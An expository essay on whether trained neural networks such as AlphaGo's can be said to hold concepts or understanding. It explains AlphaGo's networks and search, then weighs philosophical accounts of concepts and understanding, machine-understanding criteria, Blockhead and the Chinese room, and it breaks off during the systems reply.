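# Whether a neural network's internal concepts can be called understanding

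## What AlphaGo learned and why it was called intuition

AlphaGo is a computer program built to play the board game Go by DeepMind, a London company that Google acquired in 2014. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the history of the game, by four games to one. Much of its strength came from neural networks, which are mathematical models with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training through small automatic corrections. The networks learned patterns from millions of examples, without anyone programming in a definition of a good position. They evaluated positions well, but their output was numbers without reasons, and many people called this ability a kind of intuition. Philosophers, psychologists and researchers who study the insides of trained networks now disagree about whether such learned patterns amount to concepts,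 and whether having concepts amounts to understanding.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 by 19 grid. They try to surround territory and capture enemy stones by filling every empty point next to them. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) says that a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 for chess. No computer can work through all the continuations. Human players talk instead about "light" and "heavy" shapes, or about *aji*, the latent possibilities in a position. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* describes such notions as much harder to put into an algorithm than the rules.

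### How the networks learned

The 2016 program has two main networks. The policy network identifies promising moves by assigning a probability to every legal move in a position. The value network estimates the chance of winning from that position.

DeepMind's team first trained the policy network to imitate strong human players, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server. Each training step adjusted the weights slightly to raise the probability of the move the human had played. The trained network's first choice matched the human move in 57 per cent of positions it had not been trained on, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier system.

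The team then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself. Training made the copy more likely to play moves from games it had won and less likely to play moves from games it had lost. The copy beat the imitation network in more than 80 per cent of their games. It also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for each move and the network chose its moves without looking ahead.

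AlphaGo's value network at first memorised the results of its training games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one final result, so a network can score well by recognising the game. When Silver and colleagues trained the network on complete human games, its mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and actual result) was 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones. The low error on familiar games was therefore little evidence that the network could judge a position. When they instead trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, its errors on training and new positions were nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

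### One move, step by step

AlphaGo chooses its moves with a tree search, a step-by-step exploration of possible continuations, which combines the outputs of both networks. Silver and colleagues illustrate the search with a position from an informal game against Fan Hui, the European champion, whom AlphaGo beat 5–0 in a formal match in October 2015. AlphaGo was playing black and was to move.

The program first translates the board into 48 grids of numbers for the policy network. They record the colour of each stone, the empty points next to each chain of stones, and similar facts. The policy network turns these grids into a prior probability P for each legal move. The search then runs many simulated continuations. At every step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of Q + u, where Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move and u is a bonus:

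u ∝ P / (1 + N)

N is the number of times the search has already tried the move. In an invented example, the policy network gives move A a probability of 40 per cent and move B 1 per cent, so their bonuses start at 0.40 and 0.01, and the search tries A first. After 99 visits, A's bonus has shrunk to 0.004, below B's 0.01, so the search tries B next unless A's average result has been clearly better. The search therefore starts with the moves the policy network rates most probable, then relies increasingly on the results of the moves it has tried.

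When a simulation reaches the edge of the explored tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position there in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, v, and a much faster and cruder policy plays the game out to the end (a rollout), which yields a win or a loss, z. AlphaGo combines them as V = (1 − λ)v + λz, with λ = 0.5, and uses V to update the averages for every move on the path. When the search time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits.

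In the game against Fan Hui, AlphaGo's search also predicted how play would continue. Fan Hui played a different reply, but in his commentary after the game he preferred the one AlphaGo had predicted.

### How much of the strength is in the network

*Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) objects to the common habit of treating AlphaGo as a neural network, pointing out that the program combines learned functions with search techniques, some of which had been in development for half a century. Published ratings show what each part contributes. They use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about three games in four.

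| Player | Looks ahead? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016), policy network alone | No | 1,517 |
| AlphaGo, both networks, no rollouts | Yes | 2,177 |
| AlphaGo, policy network and rollouts, no value network | Yes | 2,416 |
| AlphaGo, complete, on one machine | Yes | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero, complete | Yes | 5,185 |

The last two rows come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. The paper introduced AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. It started from random play, received only the stones on the board and the recent moves as input, and used one network to produce both move probabilities and the estimate of winning. It used no rollouts. According to DeepMind (2017), it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had beaten a champion. Another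 program, AlphaZero, applied the same algorithm and network design to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

AlphaGo Zero's complete program is rated 2,130 points above its bare network, which, taken at face value, means odds of roughly 200,000 to one in the complete program's favor. The bare network is still strong. Its rating is just under the 3,144 received in the same tournament by the version that beat Fan Hui, which ran on many machines and searched at every move. Networks can also play chess well without search. *Bongard* (2026), a paper on what it calls machine intuition, cites earlier work in which a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, did so at grandmaster level.

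If the word "intuition" fits any part of AlphaGo, it fits the neural networks rather than the tree search. Falchi, a computer scientist, compares the networks to System 1, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast and automatic thought, and the tree search to System 2, which is slow and deliberate. The comparison is useful, but the two parts are less separate than it suggests. AlphaGo's search relies on the value network for half of each evaluation. In AlphaGo Zero, the search also influences the network, because training pushes the network's immediate move probabilities towards the ones the search arrived at. The network's quick judgement is therefore partly a compressed record of earlier searches.

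### Who called it intuition, and what they meant

The phrase "digital intuition" probably goes back to an editorial in *Nature*, which published the AlphaGo paper in January 2016. The idea behind it was already in DeepMind's own publicity. In *AlphaGo*, the company's announcement of 27 January, its co-founder and chief executive Demis Hassabis (2016) wrote that people play Go "primarily through intuition and feel". On the same day, Le Roux (2016) reported in *Game over?* the makers' view that the game demands intuition more than brute processing power.

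Hassabis was more specific during the match against Lee. In an interview that Byford published as *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, he credited the neural networks with adding "this aspect of intuition, if you want to call it that", and said that intuition set the top players apart. He was referring to the program's rapid judgement of moves and positions, which earlier Go programs had done badly. His qualification suggests that he did not mean to settle what kind of mental state, if any, produces those judgements.

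The computer scientist Michael Nielsen gave the fullest account in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, a column published in *Quanta Magazine* after the match. He starts from Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers had built more than 8,000 factors into the function that scored positions. One factor lowered a rook's value when a pawn of its own colour stood in its way, but by less if the pawn could move aside by capturing something. Go was hard to treat this way because strong players judge positions by "good shape" and cannot break that judgement down into a list of factors. In Nielsen's view, AlphaGo's developers had found a way to capture something very like this sense by letting a network build the scoring function out of billions of tiny adjustments.

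Nielsen therefore used "intuition" to mean an ability to recognise good positions in a way nobody can spell out as rules. Commenting on the third game, the professional player Michael Redmond similarly described human intuition as a "half-memory" of things a player knows without knowing why (*Michael Redmond on Intuition*). Nielsen also warned that people use the term for many different mental activities, and that success with some of them is no evidence about the rest. He pointed out that tiny, invisible changes to a picture could fool image-recognition networks, and that AlphaGo had needed far more games than a person learns from.

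### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played move 37 where professionals would not have thought of playing. It won the game, and the move became the standard example of machine creativity. A text on Google Arts & Culture, apparently in Fan Hui's words, calls it "a moment of inspiration" and adds that AlphaGo calculated "a one in ten thousand chance of a player selecting that move".

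That figure comes from AlphaGo's policy network, and the search used the version of that network trained to imitate people. Silver and colleagues had found that it worked better there than the stronger self-play version, presumably because humans consider a more varied set of promising moves. The number therefore estimates how likely a human player was to choose the move, not how likely AlphaGo was to play it or how good it was. The estimate is also rough, since the published accuracy figures concern the network's first choice and do not test its probabilities for moves this rare.

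The figure does show that the move lay far outside the human habits the network had absorbed, and that the policy network did not recommend it. In the invented example above, a move with a prior of one in ten thousand would match move A's bonus only after A had received about 4,000 visits. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* reasonably concludes that the move must have had a very high average value in the search to overcome such a low prior. That value came from the value network and the rollouts together, and the one-in-ten-thousand figure doesn't show how much each contributed. AlphaGo's most famous move therefore went against its intuition if the word refers only to the policy network's initial probabilities, but intuition may have played a large part if the word also covers the value network.

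Nothing in AlphaGo's calculation amounted to recognising that the move was original. The program gave the move a low probability of being played by a human and a high value, but no step compared the two numbers and marked the move as surprising. People seem to have used the word "intuition" freely, without requiring such a step. The London Review of Books (2016) used it for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the only game he won. In both cases, observers were describing a strong move that they could not explain.

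### Activations, features and representations

To go beyond observers' impressions, researchers study a network's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving an input and producing an answer. Activations change with every board position, although the network's weights are fixed after training. In the match version of the 2016 policy network, each of the twelve hidden layers computes 192 numbers for every point on the board, or 69,312 activations per layer. Each activation is a weighted sum of numbers from nearby points in the previous layer, with negative results set to zero. In the first layer, an activation depends on an area of 5 by 5 points. Each later layer extends that area by one point in every direction, so in the later layers an activation at the centre of the board can depend on all the stones.

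A feature is a pattern in these activations that responds to one property of the input. It is often a direction in a space with one axis for each activation. Every Go position is a point in that space, and a direction is a weighted mix of activations. If positions with a threatened group of stones consistently lie further along one direction than other positions do, that direction is a feature for threatened groups.

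The AlphaGo paper uses "feature" differently, for the hand-chosen grids that go into the network. In Go, a ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a chain of stones, sometimes across the whole board. Two of the 48 grids gave the 2016 network information about whether a ladder works. AlphaGo Zero had no such grids, and Silver and colleagues were surprised at how late in training it learned to handle ladders, which are among the first things human beginners learn. If AlphaGo Zero has a feature for ladders in the sense used from here on, it must have formed during training.

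A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses as information about it. The second condition is harder to establish, because a pattern might track threatened groups perfectly and still have no influence on the move the network proposes. AlphaGo's developers use the word more loosely, for whatever the layers compute from the board. When they merged the policy and value networks into one, playing strength rose by around 600 Elo points, which they attributed mainly to a "common representation" that serves both tasks. That explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from accuracy and playing strength without inspecting the activations.

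### Two separate questions

Silver and colleagues write that AlphaGo Zero progressed to "a sophisticated understanding of Go concepts", including life and death (whether a group can escape capture for good), initiative, influence and territory. Their evidence is its play. During training, its self-play games included corner sequences familiar to professionals, and it later favored variants that nobody had known. This shows that it could play as if it had the concepts. The games alone don't settle whether anything inside the network corresponds to them, or whether that would be enough for understanding.

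The other question is whether people understand the system. Nielsen wrote that such a network gets good "for reasons no one really understands", and a New Scientist article on a University of Bristol blog, *Second Article on New Scientist*, likewise said that AlphaGo's programmers don't really understand its strategies. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017) went further, arguing that all the machine's knowledge is implicit and that people can get at this knowledge only by playing against the machine.

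Whether a machine's judgments can be explained doesn't settle whether it understands the game. Deep Blue's makers could explain each factor in its evaluation of a chess position, but that alone gives no reason to say that Deep Blue understood chess. Redmond could not always say why he knew what he knew about a position, and few people would conclude that he did not understand Go.

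## What philosophers require of concepts and of understanding

Silver and colleagues credited AlphaGo Zero with understanding Go concepts, including life and death. Whether they were right depends on what having a concept requires and what understanding adds, and philosophers disagree about both. The concept of a living group is a useful test case because beginners learn it early, it follows strictly from the rules, and even strong players sometimes misjudge whether a group is alive.

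### What a player knows about a living group

In Go, a group of stones is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, however well they play. Most living groups have two eyes, which are separate empty spaces that the group surrounds. To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both. The usual rules forbid placing a stone where it would have no free point, unless the move captures something. The opponent therefore can't fill one eye completely while the other is still open.

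Suppose a black group has solid walls, no way out and only one enclosed space in which to make its two eyes. Whether it lives depends on the shape of that space.

| Enclosed space | White moves first | Black moves first | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four points in a line | Alive | Alive | Either middle point divides the space. If White takes one, Black takes the other. |
| Three points in a line | Dead | Alive | Only the middle point divides the space, so the first to move gets it. |
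| Four points in a square | Dead | Dead | No single move divides a square, and White can stop Black from dividing what is left. |

A player who has the concept can recognise life in unfamiliar shapes, anywhere on the board and in either colour. Once they judge that their group is safe, they stop adding moves to it and count its territory as theirs. They can work out what would happen if one stone stood elsewhere. Many players can also explain why the line lives and the square dies, although Redmond's remark about "half-memory" suggests that the judgement often comes before the reasons.

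### Having a concept

Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher, treats a concept as an ability to keep track of the same thing through its different appearances, which she calls same-tracking. In Go, this includes following one group as both players add stones around it, and recognising life as the same property in a long line on the side and a cramped shape in the corner. The ability doesn't require a definition, so a player who had never heard of "two eyes" could have it. A player who has the ability can still sometimes get a position wrong.

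Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply Millikan's idea to the features that researchers find inside language models. They call a feature sensitive if it responds whenever its object is present, and specific if it responds strongly only then. A feature that responded to every living group would not be specific to living groups if it responded equally to every large group, dead or alive. To find out whether a feature responds to life or to size, a researcher would need to test it on large dead groups and small living ones.

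Many philosophers add that a concept must have correct and incorrect uses. A beginner may count a false eye, a point that looks enclosed but that the opponent can force its owner to fill. This is a mistake about life that other players can point out. It is harder to say what would make a network's internal state mistaken. Beckmann and Queloz favor Mollo and Millière's answer that training selects internal states for their effects, which gives the states functions they can fail to perform. But it is hard to identify a state's function. Training rewarded AlphaGo Zero's network for matching the search's moves and predicting results, never for judging life as such. One of its states might have the function of registering life, or only of registering the sort of group that usually survives in self-play. If a rare dead group activated that state, this would be an error on the first description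 but perhaps not on the second.

#### Functional role

Other philosophers define a concept by its functional role, meaning what causes a state in a system and what that state causes. Recognition is then only half of having a concept. Beckmann and Queloz draw on recent work by Yetman and Williams, who hold that a state represents something only if it helps cause the system's behaviour towards that thing, and does so in a way that explains the system's success. An activation that tracked the safety of a group but had no effect on AlphaGo's moves would not qualify as a representation of that safety.

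The standard objection is that defenders of this view have to say which causes and effects count. A beginner at Go who sees that a group is alive concludes that it needs no more defence, while a professional also concludes that it can support an attack on the stones next to it. If every such inference belongs to the concept, the beginner and the professional have different concepts, and a machine will share neither. If only some belong, defenders need a principle for choosing them. The choice is easier in Go than usual, because the rules define capture, and a state unconnected to permanent safety from capture could hardly be the concept of life.

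#### The generality constraint

Gareth Evans proposed a stricter condition in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under his generality constraint, someone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G" and "b is F". For example, a Go player who can think that the corner group is alive and the side group is heavy (clumsy and hard to sacrifice) can also think that the side group is alive and the corner group is heavy, whether or not either is true. Evans held that this is because a thought has parts that the thinker can reuse in other thoughts. A player whose response to the corner group has no such parts might always play correctly around it without thinking that it is alive.

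AlphaGo's networks have some of this generality by design. Their hidden layers apply the same filters at every point of the board, so a feature that detected living groups in one area would detect them in most others. But a player can also suppose that a dead group is alive, to see what would follow, or deny that it is alive. A network that maps a position to an evaluation has no obvious counterpart to supposing or denying. AlphaGo's search evaluates positions that have not arisen, but it reaches them by adding stones. It never treats the group as alive without an arrangement of stones that would make it so.

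Critics find the constraint too demanding. A dog recognises its owner and its food, but few people would insist that it can think about one everything it can think about the other. Either dogs have no concepts or having concepts doesn't require free recombination. For networks, it seems more useful to measure how far recombination extends than to require that it be complete.

### How a network could form such categories

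Living groups share no shape, size, colour or location, so how anyone learns the category from examples is a puzzle. Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic*, finds the same puzzle in the empiricists, the philosophers who traced ideas back to experience. John Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley mocked this because nobody can picture such a triangle. He and David Hume held instead that people reason about particular triangles and let them stand for the rest. This doesn't explain how the mind picks suitable examples, an ability Hume attributed to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

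Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks, the type used in AlphaGo, provide a mechanism for what Locke described. Each example is a point in a space with one dimension for every property the system can tell apart. At first the categories are mixed together. In Go, for example, a line of four in one corner is close to a square of four in the same corner, which is dead, but far from a line of four in another corner, even though both lines are alive. Each layer of the network transforms the space, and training adjusts the transformations until members of a category lie closer to each other than to members of rival categories. The general idea of a triangle is then a region of the transformed space, and nobody needs to be able to picture it.

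This account relies mainly on two operations, filtering and pooling. Each filter detects a feature in one form at one place. Pooling passes on the strongest result from several neighbouring filters, so that later layers receive a signal that the feature is present, without its exact position. Buckner calls variation that makes no difference to the task "nuisance" variation. He defines one representation as more abstract than another, for a given set of tasks, if it tolerates more of the nuisance variation in those tasks. His main example is the chair. The networks he discusses found chairs in cluttered photographs with 50 to 70 per cent accuracy, in a test where chairs were the hardest of 20 categories. Related networks could run in the opposite direction and generate new, plausible chairs, and he offers this as an answer to Hume's problem.

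Buckner says that Go notions such as "influence", "connection" and "stability" largely survive rotations and small shifts, and that AlphaGo won by recognising patterns across such changes. The details of this account fit AlphaGo less well than they fit chairs. AlphaGo's 2016 policy network had no pooling, and Silver and colleagues trained it on all eight rotations and reflections of each position, so its tolerance of rotation came at least partly from the data. Buckner allows that other operations could replace pooling, so the general idea can still hold. The tolerance also has to be selective, since moving a whole living group one point along the side may change nothing, while moving one of its stones by one point can kill it.

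Edmund Husserl pressed an older objection against the empiricists, that to group things by what they have in common, one must already have picked out the respect in which they are alike. A partial reply is that prediction errors during training push the network towards the similarities that matter for its task. But AlphaGo's task is to choose moves and predict winners, and the categories that help with this may or may not match the Go concept of life.

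Buckner also discusses adversarial examples, the slightly altered pictures that Nielsen said fool image-recognition networks. He replies that he wants to explain a general mechanism in the brains of mammals under natural conditions, and that artificial images fall outside that aim. This is a fair defence of a model of the brain, but it helps less in deciding whether the network has the concept of a chair, because the failures are direct evidence of what its category includes.

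Buckner claims only that these networks have subjective representations of categories. He does not say that they have concepts in the sense associated with the logician Gottlob Frege, which requires agreement between people and objective standards of correctness. AlphaGo could therefore sort living groups much as Buckner describes and still lack the concept that Go players share. His later book is more ambitious. According to the commentary *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), the book argues that suitably built networks can explain a wide range of human and animal faculties, in ways that resemble what historical empiricists proposed.

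### From knowing to understanding

A Go player can have the concept of a living group without understanding why a particular group is alive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* reports a common intuition that understanding takes more intellectual sophistication than related states such as knowledge. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* examines a case from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard in which a house burns down, a child asks why, and the fire chief answers that the wiring was faulty. The child now knows the cause on good authority. Pritchard denies that the child understands why the house burned down, because the child has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. A Go pupil is in the same position if a teacher says that a group is alive "because it will get two eyes" and the pupil cannot see why two eyes would help.

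Grimm nevertheless defends the traditional view that understanding why something happened consists in knowing its cause. He quotes Peter Lipton's description of understanding as "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". He thinks Pritchard's case defeats only the version of this view in which knowing the cause means accepting a true sentence about it. He compares someone who trusts a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293 with someone who sees that the sum could not come out differently. Telling the first person that the result is necessary wouldn't make them see this, since they could take that on trust too. The second person accepts the sentence because they grasp the relationship itself.

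Grasping, on this account, means seeing how some things depend on others, and how a change in one would or would not change the rest. A player who understands the line of four sees that it is safe because it has two dividing points, and that it would be in danger with only one. This dependence comes from the rules rather than an ordinary physical cause, but Grimm recommends a broad notion of causation. His account also has the practical advantage that one can test for this kind of grasp by changing the position and asking what follows.

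Jonathan Kvanvig considers something broader, the understanding of a whole subject. According to Beckmann and Queloz, he describes it as grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. A Go player might learn separately that two eyes make a group safe, that a safe group needs no defence and that its surrounded points count at the end of the game. For Kvanvig, the player understands life and death only after seeing how these facts are connected.

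#### Hills's abilities

Alison Hills replaces the metaphor of grasping with a list of abilities. In one of her examples, someone learns from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms. Asked about fish, or about animals kept in better conditions, the person draws a blank. Hills concludes that they know why eating meat is wrong, supposing that it is, but do not understand why. In *Understanding Why* (2016) she names six things that a person who understands can do reasonably well. For the living group, they would be:

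1. Follow someone else's explanation of why the line of four is alive.
2. Explain it in their own words.
3. Conclude that the line is alive from the fact that it has two dividing points.
4. Draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, for example that the square is dead because no single move divides it.
5. Give the right reason when told that the line is alive.
6. Give the right reason when told that the square is dead.

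This list separates understanding from knowledge, since the pupil who trusts the teacher may fail every item from the second on. It also separates understanding from success, because a player could judge every shape correctly from memory without being able to give any reason. AlphaGo could satisfy at most the third and fourth items, and only if some internal state carries the reason and the program's evaluation depends on that state. AlphaGo can't receive or give explanations, which counts against it if explanation is part of understanding. But some of the items also test communication, and a player who couldn't state the reason might still show it by playing out the variations on a board.

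### Skill and compression

Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory they have the skill to use. One sign of this skill is seeing roughly what follows from the theory without an exact calculation. In Go, the rules serve as the theory. Anyone who knows them has all the information needed to determine whether a group is alive, and could in principle work through every continuation. A player with de Regt's kind of skill sees at once that White cannot stop the line of four from dividing.

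AlphaGo's networks do well on one half of this account, because they judge positions without exploring continuations. They do worse on the other half, because de Regt means skill in applying a theory to explain something, and in AlphaGo the search applies the rules of Go. A network can judge a position correctly without deriving that judgment from the rules, so its success alone is not the skill he describes.

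In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld argues that understanding depends on how a person stores information. Just before an exam, his logic students may be able to recite more facts about logic than he can, including a proof of 20 or 30 steps. He has not memorised the proof, but he can rebuild it from basic facts and general methods. He also describes a fellow student who learned an entire proof by heart and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step. On Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation.

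He measures size by minimum description length, the combined length of a general hypothesis and of whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained:

total length = L(H) + L(D | H)

H is the hypothesis, D is the data, and L is the number of symbols or bits needed to write something down. Suppose one player memorises whether each of 10,000 enclosed shapes is alive, which takes 10,000 bits at one bit per shape. Another uses a 500-bit rule about dividing the space, which gets 20 shapes wrong. Identifying one shape out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so listing the exceptions adds about 270. The second player has the same answers in roughly 770 bits, and the rule may also work for shapes outside the list.

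The definition explains why the early version of AlphaGo's value network, which had memorised its training games, was unsatisfactory. But it doesn't give a simple way to score networks. A network has the same number of weights whether it has stored examples or found a regularity, so you can't tell from its size which it has done.

Some compressions also seem to have nothing to do with understanding. A student might remember a shortcut for a long run of similar symbols in a proof. Wilkenfeld answers that compressions count only if people would find them useful, because understanding is a state of persons. Single facts raise another worry, because they offer little to compress. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter can know that he is late because a meeting ran long. He accepts that she has some understanding, but says his spouse has more, because she can work out what might have made the meeting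 run long and how he felt. This graded answer is plausible. The restriction to persons is more of a problem for anyone interested in AlphaGo, because a network might find an economical description of Go that humans could not use, and by definition it would not count as understanding.

### Criteria made for machines

In *Machine Understanding and Deep Learning Representation*, Tamir and Shech (2023) draw on this literature to identify three factors that researchers can look for in a network.

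- **Reliable and robust performance.** The network succeeds on new examples of its task (reliability) and on related tasks of a new kind (robustness). A network trained to predict winners would be reliable if it did well on new games. It would be robust if it could also judge the life of single groups after little or no further training.
- **Information relevance.** Its internal states keep the information that matters for the task and drop the rest.
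- **Well-structured representation.** It organises that information economically, so that small disturbances do less damage. One driver memorises a separate list of directions for every journey across a city, while another learns a map. When a road closes, only the second can easily find another way.

They make relevance precise with the information bottleneck, a method that scores a layer by two quantities. With x as the input, y as the answer and h as the layer's activations, a good layer keeps this sum small:

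H(y | h) + β I(x; h)

H(y | h) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the activations are known. I(x; h) is how much information the activations carry about the input, and β sets its weight. For the living group, a good layer would keep enough information to tell whether the group lives and discard details such as the board's orientation. Tamir and Shech cite mathematical and experimental work by Achille and Soatto in which reducing I(x; h) made networks less sensitive to irrelevant variation.

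The measure is harder to apply than it looks. If a layer produces different activations for every position, the activations identify the position completely, so I(x; h) is as high as it can be, however neatly the layer has separated living groups from dead ones. Researchers have to add noise or round the activations to detect any compression, and the result depends partly on how they do it.

Tamir and Shech answer three other objections. The first is that networks succeed only at narrow tasks. They reply that they are offering a way to measure understanding, not claiming that any existing system has enough of it. The second is that the factors are only signs of understanding. They agree, and say that such evidence comes in degrees. The third is that only something with a mind can understand. They respond that assuming this begs the question, and that comparisons are useful in any case. They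 imagine a gate that should open only for cats. A heat sensor set to the warmth of a cat would also let in a dog of the same size, while a trained network might keep the dog out because its internal states distinguish the two animals. The network is closer to understanding the task than the sensor is, even if neither understands it as a person does. The example supports a ranking, but it doesn't show where in the ranking understanding begins.

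In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, if stable "bridge principles" connect the model to its target, and if the model supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that current networks often meet these conditions but fall short of scientific understanding, because their models do not match the symbols people use, do not explicitly reduce the subject to simpler parts, and unify it only weakly. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. A Go network of this kind might use many partial patterns to predict well whether groups live or die, without containing anything that matches a player's idea of an eye. It would understand life by Freeborn's standard, which does not require it to explain anything, but not by Hills's,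 which does.

### Six criteria

These accounts, together with the wider debate about minds and meaning, suggest six criteria for judging what researchers have found in networks. Grounding and experience are the most disputed, because some philosophers think a system without them understands nothing, however well it meets the other criteria.

| Criterion | What it means for a living group | Who requires it, at least in part |
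|---|---|---|
| Re-identification | Recognising life across different shapes, places and colours | Millikan |
| Causal use | Choosing different moves because the group is alive | Functional-role theorists |
| Generalisation to new cases | Judging unfamiliar shapes, and combining "alive" with other ideas | Evans, Hills, Tamir and Shech |
| Explanation | Giving the reason why the line lives and the square dies | Hills, de Regt |
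| Grounding | Having a judgement that is about actual groups, through perception, action or shared practice | Freeborn, through bridge principles |
| Experience | Being conscious of the group as safe | Philosophers who tie understanding to consciousness |

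## Arguments that pattern learning is not understanding

Several philosophical arguments imply that AlphaGo could play perfectly and still understand nothing. Most are older than AlphaGo and are about other machines, such as programs that hold conversations or answer questions about stories. Some concern how a machine produces its answers, while others concern its connection to the world, its place in a community or its lack of experience. An argument that works against one machine can therefore fail against another.

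### A machine that looks up its answers

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the test without any intelligence. Its programmers make an enormous but finite list of every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one side always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. After each further reply from the judge, it searches again for conversations that match the whole exchange so far. To keep the answers consistent, the programmers might write what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would have said.

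The argument runs as follows:

1. The machine can reply sensibly to anything a judge could type in an hour.
2. It has no intelligence, because it only repeats replies that its programmers thought of.
3. So the ability to reply sensibly doesn't guarantee intelligence, and it matters how a machine produces its replies.

Philosophers call the machine Blockhead. Nobody could build it, since by Block's rough estimate it would need to store 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

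A lookup table for Go would store a strong move for every arrangement of stones. Each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. Such a table could beat Lee Sedol without containing any concepts, so winning alone can't show that AlphaGo has them.

AlphaGo does not work like this table. Based on its published layer sizes, the 2016 policy network has about 3.9 million weights, too few to store a separate entry for each of the 28.4 million positions it trained on. It also predicted human moves in positions that were not in its training data. An early version of the value network memorised game results, which made it closer to Blockhead.

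Block himself thought a learning machine would be a different case. One objection to his reasoning was that it would credit every machine's intelligence to its designers. He replied that designers would presumably make an intelligent machine by giving it general ways of learning and solving problems, so the intelligence would belong to the machine, just as people's intelligence is their own even if their parents did much to produce it. He contrasted this with a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but only by copying their moves. One could raise a similar doubt about AlphaGo's policy network, which learned by imitating people, but the doubt has much less force against AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games.

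The philosopher Holger Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, uses Blockhead to separate AlphaGo from Deep Blue. He thinks Deep Blue did not really play chess, because it searched a tree of moves using expert advice that people had built in. He says the objection is weaker against AlphaGo to the extent that the program taught itself. This draws the line in slightly the wrong place, because a system differs from a lookup table by generalising, while whether it learned to do so affects who deserves the credit. Deep Blue generalised without learning. It scored more than 100 million positions a second, most of which nobody had stored, whereas Blockhead can only look up stored answers. AlphaGo's early value network did learn, but it did not generalise well.

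A system that generalises may still not be intelligent. Block also imagines a computer that predicts what a philosopher will type by calculating the path of every particle in the philosopher's body. It could handle new questions indefinitely, but Block thinks it would be computing particle paths, not doing philosophy. He says that Blockhead lacks "richness" of processing, but admits that he cannot say much about what this is. His argument therefore leaves AlphaGo's case open and gives a reason to look inside the network, as Beckmann and Queloz do with language models.

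### The Chinese room

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. He aimed his argument first at programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that the man had not eaten the hamburger, although the story did not say so.

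Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more Chinese characters. He recognises them only by their shapes, follows the rules and passes other characters out. To the people outside, these are perfect answers to their questions. Searle doesn't know that anyone has asked a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning:

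1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Alan Turing described a forerunner of this idea in 1948, a "paper machine" for chess. It was a set of written instructions that a person could follow without knowing that they were about chess. Someone who had never heard of Go could likewise take the grids of numbers that describe a position and do the arithmetic of AlphaGo's policy network by hand. One position would take about 1.4 billion multiplications, or 44 years at one per second without a break. At the end the person would have a number for each point on the board, and the highest would mark a good move, but the person would not know that it was a move.

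#### The systems reply

Many critics accept that Searle in the room understands no Chinese, but say that he is only one part of a larger system that does understand it. The system also includes the rulebook, the stored characters and the notes he makes as he works. Searle answers that he could memorise all of this and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means.

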